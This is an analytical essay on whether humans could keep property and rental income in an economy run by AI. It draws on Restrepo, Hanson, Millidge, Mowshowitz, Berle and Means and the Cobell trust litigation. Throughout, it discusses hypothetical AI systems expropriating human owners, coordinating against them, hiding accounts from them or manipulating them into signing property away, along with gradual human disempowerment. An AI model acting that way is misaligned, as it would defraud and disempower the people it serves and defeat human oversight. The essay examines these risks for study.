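# Whether humans could keep their property, and a small income from it, in a much larger economy run by AI

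## The question: living off property in an economy run by machines

Most income today comes from work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, puts wages at roughly 60% of all income, with the other 30 to 40% going to the owners of machines, land and companies. Suppose that AI systems and robots came to do nearly all productive work, so that human labour earned almost nothing, and that this machine economy grew to thousands or millions of times the size of today's. Some people might upload their minds into computers or upgrade themselves to keep pace. The rest, the legacy humans, would have to live on rent in the broad sense: dividends, interest, land rent, or a state payment they are entitled to. The dispute is whether they could keep collecting it when they produced nothing that anyone needed and could not defend their property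 against those who ran the economy.

### Why the wage share would vanish

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives the decline of wages from two assumptions: every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computation, and the economy's computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price climbs without bound. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows. Because the number of human workers is limited, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that the work saves, since a machine would be cheaper if an employer had to pay more. Supplementary jobs that humans still do pay even less, because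 otherwise it would be worth automating them too.

The wage share of income can be no larger than *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce everything human workers do. This limit goes to zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one brain, which gives an *H* of about 10²⁸ for eight billion people. Existing computers perform about 10²¹ in total, so the limit is still close to 100%. It would fall below 1% once computing power reached about 10³⁰, and Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for computing power.

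Wages need not fall even if labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In Restrepo's model, total wages never drop below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. But this holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are also scarce, people in the zone have to compete for them with the machine economy. Restrepo answers that the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that humans own those resources. That may be right, but it assumes that humans keep their property, which is the question at issue.

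### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared humans in an economy run by machines to a person choosing a country to retire to. He made the comparison in "Prefer Law to Values", a blog post that Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* dates to 10 October 2009. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reprints the passage. Retirees do not expect to have many skills to sell. They mostly need the inhabitants to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights", and it matters much less whether the inhabitants share their values. Hanson added that the robots should keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. If they did, a retirement income in so rich a world would buy humans a comfortable place, though not a central one.

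The idea goes back to Hanson's earlier work on uploads, which are software models of particular human brains. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that trained uploads would multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and that wages would fall towards the least that any capable upload would accept. He expected total wealth to rise anyway, so that ordinary people who held a spread of assets, including shares in the firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. He advised those who did not want to become much-copied uploads to get used to the prospect of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

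Hanson kept this picture in later writings and based a policy on it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers written some time after April 2010, Hanson recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, and thought this far more workable than trying to prove that AI systems and all their successors would have benign values. In the book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson calls the uploads "ems", short for emulations. In Hanson's summary of the book for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, all humans retire quickly, and as a group they get richer fast. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed, and their era may last only a year or two.

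That speed makes a long retirement riskier. The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Hanson on Econlib (2016), calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a single human year would be around 40%. (This implies about a hundred em generations a year.) Hanson replied that in the book he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what came after the first year or two. Caplan's arithmetic assumes that every generation carries the same independent risk. The total is lower if a rule becomes safer the longer people and ems follow it. Even so, thirty years of human retirement would be thirty thousand years to minds running a thousand times faster, and no legal system has lasted nearly that long.

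### Four outcomes

People on either side of the dispute are often talking about different things when they ask whether humans would "keep their property". There are at least four possible outcomes:

1. Humans keep most of the wealth. The human share, which is the fraction of all wealth or income that belongs to humans, stays high, and human owners decide what the machine economy is for.
2. Humans keep a tiny share that is nevertheless a large income, along with the legal means to defend it.
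3. Somebody keeps humans alive, perhaps in comfort, but humans have no rights that they can enforce.
4. Humans lose everything, including the means to live.

If the economy grew enough, humans could have a large income from a small share of it. If it grew a millionfold while the human share fell to a tenth of one percent, humans would together receive a thousand times today's total income. They would also have lost nearly all their influence in the world. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls this sort of decline "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose relative wealth and influence without violence and without losing all their rights.

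A rentier and a dependant might live equally well for centuries, but only the rentier has a claim to enforce if the payments stop. In *Dos Capital*, an essay from about New Year 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that once people without capital also lack leverage, whatever they receive is charity, even if it arrives as a government transfer. Mowshowitz expects the cost to be small relative to total wealth. That makes charity more likely, but the recipients would still have no right to it.

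### The two arguments

The argument that humans would lose their property runs as follows.

1. Legacy humans become unproductive and weak.
2. They still hold claims on things that others want, such as land, energy and shares in companies.
3. Those who run the economy could stop honouring these claims, whether by force, by changing the law or by persuading humans to give them up.
4. Those who run the economy would gain by doing so.
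5. Nothing else stops them.
6. Therefore humans lose their property.

The premises apply equally well whether "those who run the economy" are AI systems, a small group of humans who control the AI, or humans who have upgraded themselves.

The argument for retention is shorter.

1. Honouring human claims costs a tiny fraction of what the machine economy produces.
2. Breaking them is risky for every other owner.
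3. Therefore those who run the economy honour them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, gives a first approximation of the test behind the fourth premise of the argument for loss: anyone strong enough to rob a human will do so when the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than what the human would have made by keeping it. In the machine economy the human produces next to nothing, so the test reduces to whether the property is worth more than it costs to steal. The second premise of the retention argument is a claim about that cost, and also that something else stops the takers. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about seventy retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy protected retirees from robbery. If they were right, the argument for loss would need only to add that AI systems lack empathy for humans. Hanson thinks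 there are also economic reasons not to rob retirees.

The retention argument, however, is not valid as it stands. A small cost and some risk do not establish its conclusion without a further, substantial premise, which is that the risk outweighs the gain for the particular parties who decide. An owner who expected to come out ahead in any upheaval might take the risk for even a modest gain.

The retention argument also supports some of the four outcomes much better than others. If humans held most of the wealth, honouring their claims would be expensive and the gain from taking their wealth would be enormous. Hanson grants in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that preying on a group is profitable only if the group is large enough. Mowshowitz, who argues the other side, expects AI systems to coordinate against human owners at some point if humans are not losing their wealth fast enough. The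 argument can therefore best defend a small human share, and a forecast that the share will shrink is no objection to it.

### Who holds what

Hanson has argued since 1994 that humans could keep their property. Guive Assadi agrees, and would extend property rights to AI systems so that they too have something to lose if ownership collapses generally. *The case for AI property rights*, last edited on 3 January 2026, argues that expropriating humans would threaten AI owners even if humans were "pure rentiers". Assadi defended the position at length in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AXRP podcast from 15 February 2026.

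The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel only partly belongs with them. He and Trammell wrote "Capital in the 22nd Century", the essay Mowshowitz was answering. It forecasts that, without heavy redistribution, inequality among humans would grow without bound until the most patient investors owned galaxies. As Mowshowitz points out, Patel and Trammell take for granted that humans remain the main holders of capital and that property claims hold at any scale. They therefore assume the first of the four outcomes and worry about which humans would enjoy it.

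Mowshowitz thinks these assumptions are close to absurd, and quotes two others who agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, objected to treating human property law as if it were a law of physics, and likened a human title deed to an index card waved at the sea. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, listed the belief that "private property will always be sacred and human" as the second level of "cope", one step up from the belief that one's labour will always be valuable. In Mowshowitz's summary of Kulveit's case, the human share of capital falls to zero, as does the human share of useful capacity for violence, so humans can no longer make effective threats and then lose control of the state. Yudkowsky's objection is about whether AI systems would care about human law at all. Kulveit's is harder for Hanson to answer because it would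 apply even if AI systems began by obeying that law.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (May 2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that new wealth would leak steadily to AI systems until the human share approached zero, even if peace and the rule of law held throughout. Millidge also thinks it possible that almost all humans would live in "incredible richness and abundance" while this happened, and expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power. This is very close to Hanson's rich but marginalized lineage, although Millidge is usually grouped with those who expect humans to lose out, as the essay's title suggests. The two differ mainly over how to regard this outcome. Hanson calls it retirement and recommends preparing for it, whereas Millidge sees humanity giving up control of the future and would prevent the rise of autonomous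 AI populations that can copy and support themselves.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* makes the best case for a large human share. The commenter argues that humans would probably keep most of the capital if AI systems were reliably devoted to their human owners, much as aristocrats would have if their share of industrialists and workers had been dedicated to enriching them. This argument relies on the AI systems' values, whereas Hanson relies on law.

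### One dominant AI or many

Hanson, Assadi and Millidge all imagine many AI systems gradually gaining power in an economy they share with humans. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that uploads should live, lend and sell among ordinary people, using the same institutions, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries.

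If a single AI quickly became stronger than everyone else combined, most of the dispute would disappear. Such an AI would have no fellow owners to alarm and would not need the existing economy, so the second premise of the retention argument would be false. Assadi accepts this. The fate of human property would then depend on the AI's values, and the advice to prefer law to values would not help. Many AI systems that coordinated perfectly would pose the same problem, since they could act as one.

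In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion" at 5 to 10%. In this scenario, AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the supply of chips stays fixed, which is the usual route proposed to a single dominant AI. The estimate is a personal judgement, based partly on the view that research yields less when chips and fresh data do not grow along with it. The higher the chance, the less likely the retention argument is to apply, even if it is sound for a world of many owners.

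## Legal title and de facto property rights

Lawyers and economists often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The owner of a house may use it, earn income from it, exclude other people, and sell it or give it away. These rights can belong to different people. A tenant can use a house but cannot sell it, while the landlord collects the rent but cannot move in until the lease ends. Humans could therefore keep some rights over their property and lose others.

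### Economic and legal rights

A person can also have a right in law but not in practice. Yoram Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, distinguishes legal rights, which the state assigns, from economic rights. An economic right over a good is the ability, "in expected terms", to consume it directly or exchange it for something else. In Barzel's account, people ultimately want economic rights, and legal rights are a means of getting them. A good that is easy to steal or hard to exchange therefore gives its owner weaker economic rights, even if the legal title is the same.

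Barzel and Douglas Allen make the idea more exact in the chapter *Economic Property Rights* (2023), where they also call economic rights "de facto" rights. For one owner of a field, the rights can be set out in a grid. The rows are the field's attributes, such as its area, soil and trees, and the columns are the possible rights over them. The entry *b*(*j*, *r*) is the probability that the owner gets their way when exercising right *r* over attribute *j*. An entry of 1 is a perfect right, and an entry of 0 means that somebody else holds the right or that nobody does. A title deed may cover the whole grid, but it does not determine these probabilities. Legal rights usually raise them, because police and courts tend to back legal owners, yet Barzel and Allen conclude that legal rights are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for economic ones. Squatters have some economic rights without a deed.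 Employees who print their Christmas letters on the office copier also have some economic rights over it, because stopping them would cost the firm too much.

An owner can lose any right in the bundle of property rights while still holding the deed. People may legally walk through Central Park at eleven at night, but a robber can stop them. A landowner is entitled to stop a tenant farmer from exhausting the soil, but watching the farmer may cost more than the soil is worth. Shareholders lose income when a manager diverts profits. Owners can't sell if a government forbids it, or if no buyer trusts the registry to record the purchase.

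*Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes another of Barzel's papers, which defines property rights by what people "believe they can do" rather than what they can actually do. The two are usually close, since an owner such as a landlord notices when the rent stops. But people who cannot follow how a company works may still believe they have a right they have already lost. Actual ability is therefore the better measure for humans who own shares in firms run by AI.

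### What a title rests on

A legal title has an effect only if somebody keeps the record, somebody notices violations, and somebody is able and willing to act on them. Jan Kulveit complains that most economic models take this as given. Kulveit points out that in practice a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. Enforcement depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its capacity to monitor, and its willingness to act as an independent enforcer.

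A correct ownership record may be useless if the enforcer loses interest in acting on it. If monitoring fails, owners lose income without anyone noticing. A false record is worse, because an honest enforcer will act on it against the true owner. In an economy run by AI systems, those systems would presumably keep the records, monitor the income and enforce the claims, so humans would depend on them even to prove that they owned anything.

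Kulveit's point shows that a forecast of secure property is also a forecast about government and power, but not that the weak would lose what they own. Few homeowners today could defend a house against the police or an army, and a small child can own shares. Their property is safe as long as the people who run the registries, police and courts have reasons to keep running them the same way. Whether AI systems would have such reasons is an open question.

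Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, compares a title deed to an index card waved at the sea. He is right that a title has no force of its own over a being that does not care about the law and that nobody can compel. But the sea has no property to lose and cannot join an agreement, so the comparison fits a single dominant AI much better than the many AI owners Assadi has in mind. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who objects that property has not historically survived changes of this size. This objection rests on historical evidence and could be true even if AI systems cared about law.

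Humans could also lose all their property even if ownership records, monitoring and enforcement worked perfectly. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI which nominally respected property rights could find a way to get people to sign their property away in a legally binding form. The essay doesn't demonstrate this, but the worry is familiar in human law. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable systems to a five-year-old dealing with adults, a mismatch from which the law partly protects children. Similar protection for legacy humans might mean restricting their right to sell property in order to preserve their other rights over it.

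A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* replied that lasting property rights are at least possible, because an AI might follow its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended, as the commenter thinks current systems do. The specification could then help protect human titles, but the company could rewrite it.

### Shareholders who cannot follow their managers

Large companies separated ownership from control long before AI. In the classic account, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means wrote that someone who invests in a modern corporation gives up the position of an independent owner and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

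A year earlier, Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had defined ownership and control. Owners have interests in an enterprise, meaning that they can expect to benefit from it, and whoever controls it has power over it. When a child inherits a business, the child has the interests and a guardian has the power. In a company, control belongs to whoever can choose the board of directors. At the end of 1929 the largest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. Small stockholders could stay away from the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign their votes over to a committee picked by the management. The managers could therefore choose their own successors. Stockholders did sometimes revolt, as in 1929, when a minority group threw out the managers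 of the Childs restaurant chain.

In their chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means use arithmetic to explain why it matters how much of a company's stock the people in control own. Suppose those people make $1 million at the company's expense by selling it property. If they own 60% of the stock, they lose $600,000 as stockholders and still come out $400,000 ahead. In general, a group that owns a share *s* of the stock keeps 1 − *s* of whatever it takes. The directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad together held at most 0.7%, so they would have kept at least $993,000. A manager who owned no stock, which might be the case for an AI, would keep the full $1 million.

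Courts restrained managers by requiring them to pay attention, be loyal to the company and show reasonable prudence. Berle and Means thought these duties were the only safeguard a shareholder could enforce. If shareholders could neither choose the managers nor hold them to any duty, a share would be "a piece of paper" whose value depended only on the managers' good nature, good faith or economic advantage. The duties had gaps. For example, if a director knew that the company had struck oil and bought shares from a stockholder who did not know, most court decisions of the time let the director keep the profit.

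Later historians have disputed how typical these companies were. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, review the challenges and find a very mixed pattern, but still think the separation of ownership and control is a fair starting point for studying American companies. Shareholders without control have continued to collect dividends. Owners can therefore lose control and keep the income, provided that auditors, courts and a market for the shares keep working.

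Millidge expects AI managers to widen the gap between legal ownership and practical control. Managers already know their company well, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little time for each and can mostly just prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would also think faster than the owners, coordinate more easily with each other, and work in new industries that humans barely understood. Millidge concludes that humans could lose practical control well before their share of the wealth shrinks. Millidge also expects that share to shrink, for other reasons.

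The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on whom the owners can hire. An investor with a capable and loyal AI auditor might understand a company far better than any stockholder understood the Pennsylvania Railroad. But the investor would have to trust the auditor, whose loyalty may be as hard to check as the managers'.

### The Native American trust accounts

For more than a century, the United States government managed land and money for Native American owners without being able to tell them how much they had. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, divided reservation land into plots for individuals. The government held legal title in trust, and the owners could not sell or lease the land without the government's permission. Rent, timber money and mineral royalties went to the government, which was supposed to pass them on through Individual Indian Money accounts. The Department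 of the Interior's *Interior and Justice Department Announce Settlement of Cobell Lawsuit* (2009) gives the number of accounts as over 300,000.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports that the government, as trustee, admitted it did not know the exact number of accounts or the correct balance of each. The Treasury had let officials destroy documents more than six years and seven months old. Each generation of heirs had further divided ownership of the land, until 58,000 tracts had over 1.4 million separate interests, or about 24 per tract.

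In 1996 the banker Elouise Cobell became lead plaintiff in a suit on behalf of the account holders. Berger's *Elouise Cobell* quotes her complaint that officials were mismanaging "our own money" and that "we can't fire them". At first the plaintiffs asked only for their legal costs and an accounting, a statement of what the trust had received and paid out.

A district court ruled for the plaintiffs in 1999, finding that the government had breached its duty, and an appeals court agreed in 2001. But when the district judge ordered a detailed accounting in September 2003, Congress responded within months by suspending any obligation to carry it out until the end of 2004, unless Congress defined the obligation sooner. In January 2008 a new judge, James Robertson, found that an adequate accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide. That August he awarded the plaintiffs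 $455.6 million. They had sought about $47 billion, using a method he considered badly flawed.

The appeals court threw out both of Robertson's rulings on 24 July 2009. Chief Judge Sentelle (2009), in *Cobell v. Salazar*, confirmed that the owners had a right to an accounting, but only to the best one the government could produce with whatever money Congress chose to spend. A complete accounting might have taken two hundred years. Checking a transaction under $500 cost more, on average, than the sum involved.

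The two sides settled on 7 December 2009 for $3.4 billion. Congress authorised the settlement a year later, a judge approved it in mid-2011, and it became final on 24 November 2012. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2011) expected payments to as many as half a million people. But $2 billion was for buying up fragmented interests in land, which left $1.4 billion to settle the owners' claims. The people with a claim to an accounting never got a full one, and each was to receive $1,000 whatever their account should have contained.

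The case supports both sides of the dispute over human property. The account holders sued a government with an army, won on the law and collected a large sum, but the government's own legislature decided how much to spend on the remedy. Robertson found no evidence of theft on the scale that the plaintiffs' figures implied, but decades of bad record-keeping were enough to leave people unable to show what the trust owed them. An AI trustee could keep perfect accounts at almost no cost, so the excuse that checking is too expensive would be much weaker, but it might still decline to show the accounts to the owners.

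The trust is also relevant to the idea of protecting legacy humans by limiting what they can sell. Each trust was originally meant to end after some years, leaving the owner with an unrestricted title. Large amounts of land passed to non-Native owners under the allotment policy. In 1934 Congress abandoned the policy and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Restricting sales protected owners from buyers but left them vulnerable to the trustee. Humans might face the same tradeoff if AI systems could talk them into signing almost anything.

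### A dividend and little else

Suppose a woman owns a thousandth of a company run by AI systems and receives $100,000 from it every January, but cannot check its profits, replace its managers or sell her shares. She has legal title and an income, but not the practical control that usually comes with owning shares.

Suppose a shareholder receives income from her shares but cannot sell them and has no say in how the company uses its assets. She can spend the income, but she cannot exclude anyone from the assets, since the managers could take what belongs to the shareholders without her finding out. Because she cannot sell, she also has no market price from which to learn what other people think the shares are worth.

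A shareholder who has kept only the income from her shares may have less of it than she thinks. Suppose she owns 0.1% of a company and receives $100,000 a year. If the company has $100 million a year to distribute, she is getting her full share. If it has $10 billion, she is getting 1% of what it owes her, and she can't tell the difference from the deposit. Barzel defines the economic owner of an asset as the person who gains when its value rises and loses when it falls. If her payment stays at $100,000 whatever the company earns, then someone else is the economic owner of her shares by that definition.

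An owner who had been paid on time for twenty years would have good reason to expect the next payment. But this record would be weak evidence that she could enforce her right to the money if the managers preferred to keep it, because they may never have had a reason to stop paying.

Of the powers the shareholder lacks, a working court would probably help her most, because it could order the company to open its books and then to pay. Each of the others would help less on its own. If she could sell her shares, she could exchange the dividends for a lump sum, but buyers would not pay much for profits they could not see either. If she could replace the managers without seeing the accounts, she would not know when to do it or whether the new managers were any better. If she could only see the accounts, she would know how much she was losing but could do nothing about it. Without a working court,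 she has Berle and Means's piece of paper, and her dividend depends on the managers' goodwill or advantage. Anyone making the retention argument would then have to show that paying her was always to the managers' advantage.

### Four tests

There are four practical tests of whether legacy humans have kept their property, and the first is whether they can verify what it earns. Someone they have chosen and can dismiss must be able to see and understand the accounts. They need not read the accounts themselves, and few shareholders do today. It would be a good sign if audits sometimes found a shortfall and the company then repaid it.

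Owners must also be able to turn down an offer, a reorganisation or a change in the terms and keep what they had before. If nearly everyone accepts whatever an AI adviser proposes, the formal right to refuse is poor evidence that owners could refuse in practice.

To pass the third test, owners must be able to sell to a buyer they choose and put the proceeds somewhere safer. Swapping shares in one company for shares in another does not help if the same AI systems run both companies, or if both depend on the same registry.

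Finally, de facto property rights depend on whether human owners can win in court against a stronger party and then collect. The Cobell plaintiffs had won on the law by 2001 but did not have a final settlement until late 2012. Lawsuits between humans of similar means are weak evidence of this ability. Better evidence would be cases in which a human sued a powerful AI-run company for a large sum, won and received the money, provided that AI systems had not already gained influence over the courts or the legislature.

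Hardly any owner today would pass all four tests perfectly, and Barzel and Allen think that almost no property right is certain. A fair standard for legacy humans is roughly what an ordinary investor can do now, with help from auditors, lawyers and a stock exchange. A person who owned only a billionth of the economy could meet it. Even a large share on paper would not guarantee this, since humans could hold legal title to half the economy and still fail every test.

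## How a shrinking share can still be a growing income

Even if human owners pass all four tests and nobody takes their property by force, fraud or legislation, the human share could keep falling as long as the economy grows, because a share depends on what others acquire as well as what the owner keeps. But people who live on rent care mainly about how much they receive and what it can buy.

### The arithmetic

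Total human income *H* is the human share *s* multiplied by the economy's total income *Y*:

*H* = *s* × *Y*

Human income therefore rises whenever total income grows by a larger factor than the human share shrinks by. Suppose humans start out owning everything, and each time the economy doubles, leakage to new owners costs them a fraction *k* of their share. After *n* doublings their share is (1 − *k*)ⁿ and total income is 2ⁿ times larger, so human income is [2(1 − *k*)]ⁿ times what it was at the start. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, with these results:

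| Share lost at each doubling | Human share after 20 doublings | Human income compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 127,000 times |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3,300 times |
| 50% | 0.0001% | the same |
| 60% | 0.000001% | about 1% |

If the economy doubles, humans keep the same income if their share of it falls by half, and they get poorer if it falls by more.

These are percentages of the human share, not of the new wealth. When an economy doubles, only half of its wealth is new. If humans keep everything they had but miss out on 20% of the new wealth that would otherwise have come to them, their share falls by 10%. A 50% fall means they get none of the new wealth. A 60% fall means they also lose some of what they already had, for example because their old assets become obsolete or they spend their capital. Over enough doublings, diverting new wealth can therefore make the human share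 arbitrarily small without reducing human income, though that income may not buy as much as before.

### The case where nothing leaks

The best-known forecast for a fully automated economy, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel 2025), assumes that humans lose none of their share. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When owners built more machines for the same number of workers, each extra machine was less useful and each worker became more valuable, so returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can replace workers in everything, this check on inequality disappears. Nearly all income goes to owners, and those who save most become increasingly richer than the rest.

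Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the most patient among the people who were richest at the transition and their heirs. These owners would also have to take the right amount of risk, which is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes. That rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it favours investments that grow fast without much danger of ruin.

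Many people could be poor even if the human share were large. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that the poorest half hold about 1% of the public stock that American households own. People with nothing would gain nothing from a 127,000-fold increase, and would depend on relatives, charity or the state. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive worldwide tax on capital, but expect it to be hard to enforce because robot factories could move almost anywhere.

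Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, but rejects the assumption that humans go on owning the capital. The best returns, Mowshowitz points out, would go to AI systems that somebody had directly or indirectly instructed to seek them. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own it, and would find it very difficult to operate and trade if it did not. Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel considered charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as a growing owner of capital.

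This objection is hard to answer, because nothing in Trammell and Patel's reasoning about saving applies only to humans. Patel himself later suggested, in the 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, that selection would favour AI systems, or firms that include them, that keep growing, and that these would probably save more and have little interest in services performed by humans. Trammell and Patel may therefore be right that the most patient owners will end up with the wealth, but those owners need not be human.

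### Why new wealth might go to AI systems

Millidge's case for leakage draws on the Industrial Revolution, when landowners began with most of the capital but industrialists ended up with most of the new wealth. Those industrialists were human, so the human share stayed at 100%. New owners reduce the human share only if they are AI systems that can keep what they earn.

Trammell and Patel expect the opposite result from the same turnover of firms. Today, founders and early employees get part of the gains from new companies, which stops the biggest investors from getting everything. Trammell and Patel argue that this will end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns as capital. Millidge, by contrast, imagines autonomous AI agents with their own money. They disagree mostly about whether AI systems will be owners or property, and economics alone can't settle that.

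Millidge gives several reasons why humans would not get all of the new wealth if AI systems can own things. One is that the new economy will need new kinds of capital. People who own most of today's assets might own little of what matters later, such as AI systems, computing power or things nobody can yet name. Houses, for example, make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. It plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy, and much of its value comes from being near other people.

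Owning a small slice of everything, known as indexing, would remove the need to pick which assets will succeed, but Millidge doubts that this is possible during an upheaval. An index fund mainly holds established companies, whereas most of the growth comes from new ones. Some of these need so little outside money that their founders can reinvest the profits and never sell a stake. Patel points out in the interview that a very small part of the economy of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created since, and that anyone who didn't own that part would have seen their wealth stagnate.

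There is some evidence that indexing has become harder. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of secret technology, which outsiders struggle to value. But Trammell told Patel that indexing is still not that hard, because private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of companies above a tiny size. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

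These figures suggest how much income humans might lose through imperfect indexing. If they could buy into all but a fifth of the new wealth, they would lose 10% of their share each time the economy doubled, and after twenty doublings they would have 127,000 times their original income. This estimate is too high if private firms produce much more than a fifth of the growth, as they might in the early years of a new industry, but too low if humans own most of those firms, as they do today.

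Millidge's next reason is that borrowers can keep part of what they earn with the capital owners lend them. Suppose an AI system borrows $100 from a human at 10% interest and earns 14% with it. The AI keeps $4, which it can invest for itself. To prevent this, human lenders would have to act as a single monopolist and charge every borrower the most it was willing to pay. They would also have to know what each borrower could do with the money, and an AI system in an industry that humans barely understood would know this far better than they did.

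Competition between borrowers would close some of this gap. Millidge notes that in the Industrial Revolution, skilled industrialists were rare and landowners were relatively plentiful, so the industrialists could get good terms. But AI systems are easy to copy, and if thousands of equally capable systems competed to borrow the same $100, they would bid the interest rate up towards 14%.

A more recent model, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), supports this reply. It assumes that AI can do every essential task and that its software can spread to whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income that goes to AI software may rise sharply for a while but eventually tends towards zero, while the share that goes to physical capital, including computers and robots, tends towards 100%. A human who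 owned robots would be in a stronger position than one who owned shares in a company that sold only software.

Millidge's last reason is that fortunes turn over quickly in a fast-growing economy. Even if existing owners lose only 1% of the value in each round of growth, the losses compound, and Millidge estimates that existing owners today probably get less than half of the total. If humans received half of the new wealth, they would lose 25% of their share each time the economy doubled. After twenty doublings, they would own 0.3% of the economy, but their income would be about 3,300 times larger. If they received only a tenth of the new wealth, their income would still be nearly seven times larger than it was originally.

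Faster growth would speed this up but would not by itself change the outcome. At 3% growth a year, twenty doublings take about 470 years, and at 30% they take about 53. Humans would lose the same share at each doubling unless rapid change also made them worse at investing. It probably would, to some degree, because a retired person who reviews a portfolio once a year would miss a lot in an economy that doubled every thirty months.

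All of this assumes that total income grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which that growth is not guaranteed. AI agents divert resources to their own expansion, and this "resource leak" competes with both human consumption and reinvestment. In the stable case, the agents add enough output to cover their own costs and a massive increase in human consumption. In the unstable case, the leak grows alongside hidden risks until many agents fail at once and the capital stock shrinks. Human income would then fall, because both total income and the human share of it would be smaller.

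### Losing share by spending

The human share can fall even if nothing leaks. Legacy humans will presumably spend part of their returns, since living on them is the point of retirement, and AI owners might reinvest everything. Let both groups earn a return *r* each year, and let humans consume a fraction *c* of theirs. After *t* years, human wealth has grown by a factor of

[1 + *r*(1 − *c*)]ᵗ

and AI wealth has grown by a factor of (1 + *r*)ᵗ. If *c* is above zero, the second factor eventually becomes larger than the first by any multiple.

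For example, suppose that humans start with 99% of all wealth and AI systems with 1%. Both earn 10% a year on their wealth, but humans spend half of their income while AI systems reinvest all of theirs. Human wealth then grows at 5% a year and AI wealth at 10%, so the human share shrinks even if nobody cheats or outwits them. It falls to about 49% after a hundred years and 0.9% after two hundred. By then, humans' wealth and annual spending are both about 17,000 times what they were at the start.

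If the same humans spent only 5% of their returns, they would still own more than 97% of the economy after two hundred years. Saving that much might not feel like a sacrifice once they were rich, because a person who has enough can save most of any further income. In the interview, Trammell points out that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more than those who do, and so will end up with most of the wealth. An AI system with an unlimited demand for computing power would be an extreme case. But as long as few humans spend more than their returns, the difference in saving reduces humans' share of the economy, not their income.

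The example assumes that returns stay at 10% however much capital people and AI systems build. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions this sort of assumption in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. Savers must earn enough to cover their equipment's loss in value, plus 3 to 5% a year for waiting. Fast progress increases that loss because new chips make older ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, capital can keep growing forever only if it always produces at least 33% a year. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level.

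Albrecht uses this to argue that wages would disappear only in a "knife-edge" case, where either machines could perfectly replace humans in every task or capital grew without limit. Otherwise the owners' share of income might level off at 70 or 80%, and workers would get the rest. This would be good for legacy humans, because the human share could not fall below the share that went to human workers. Restrepo reaches a different conclusion because his model lets computing power grow without limit.

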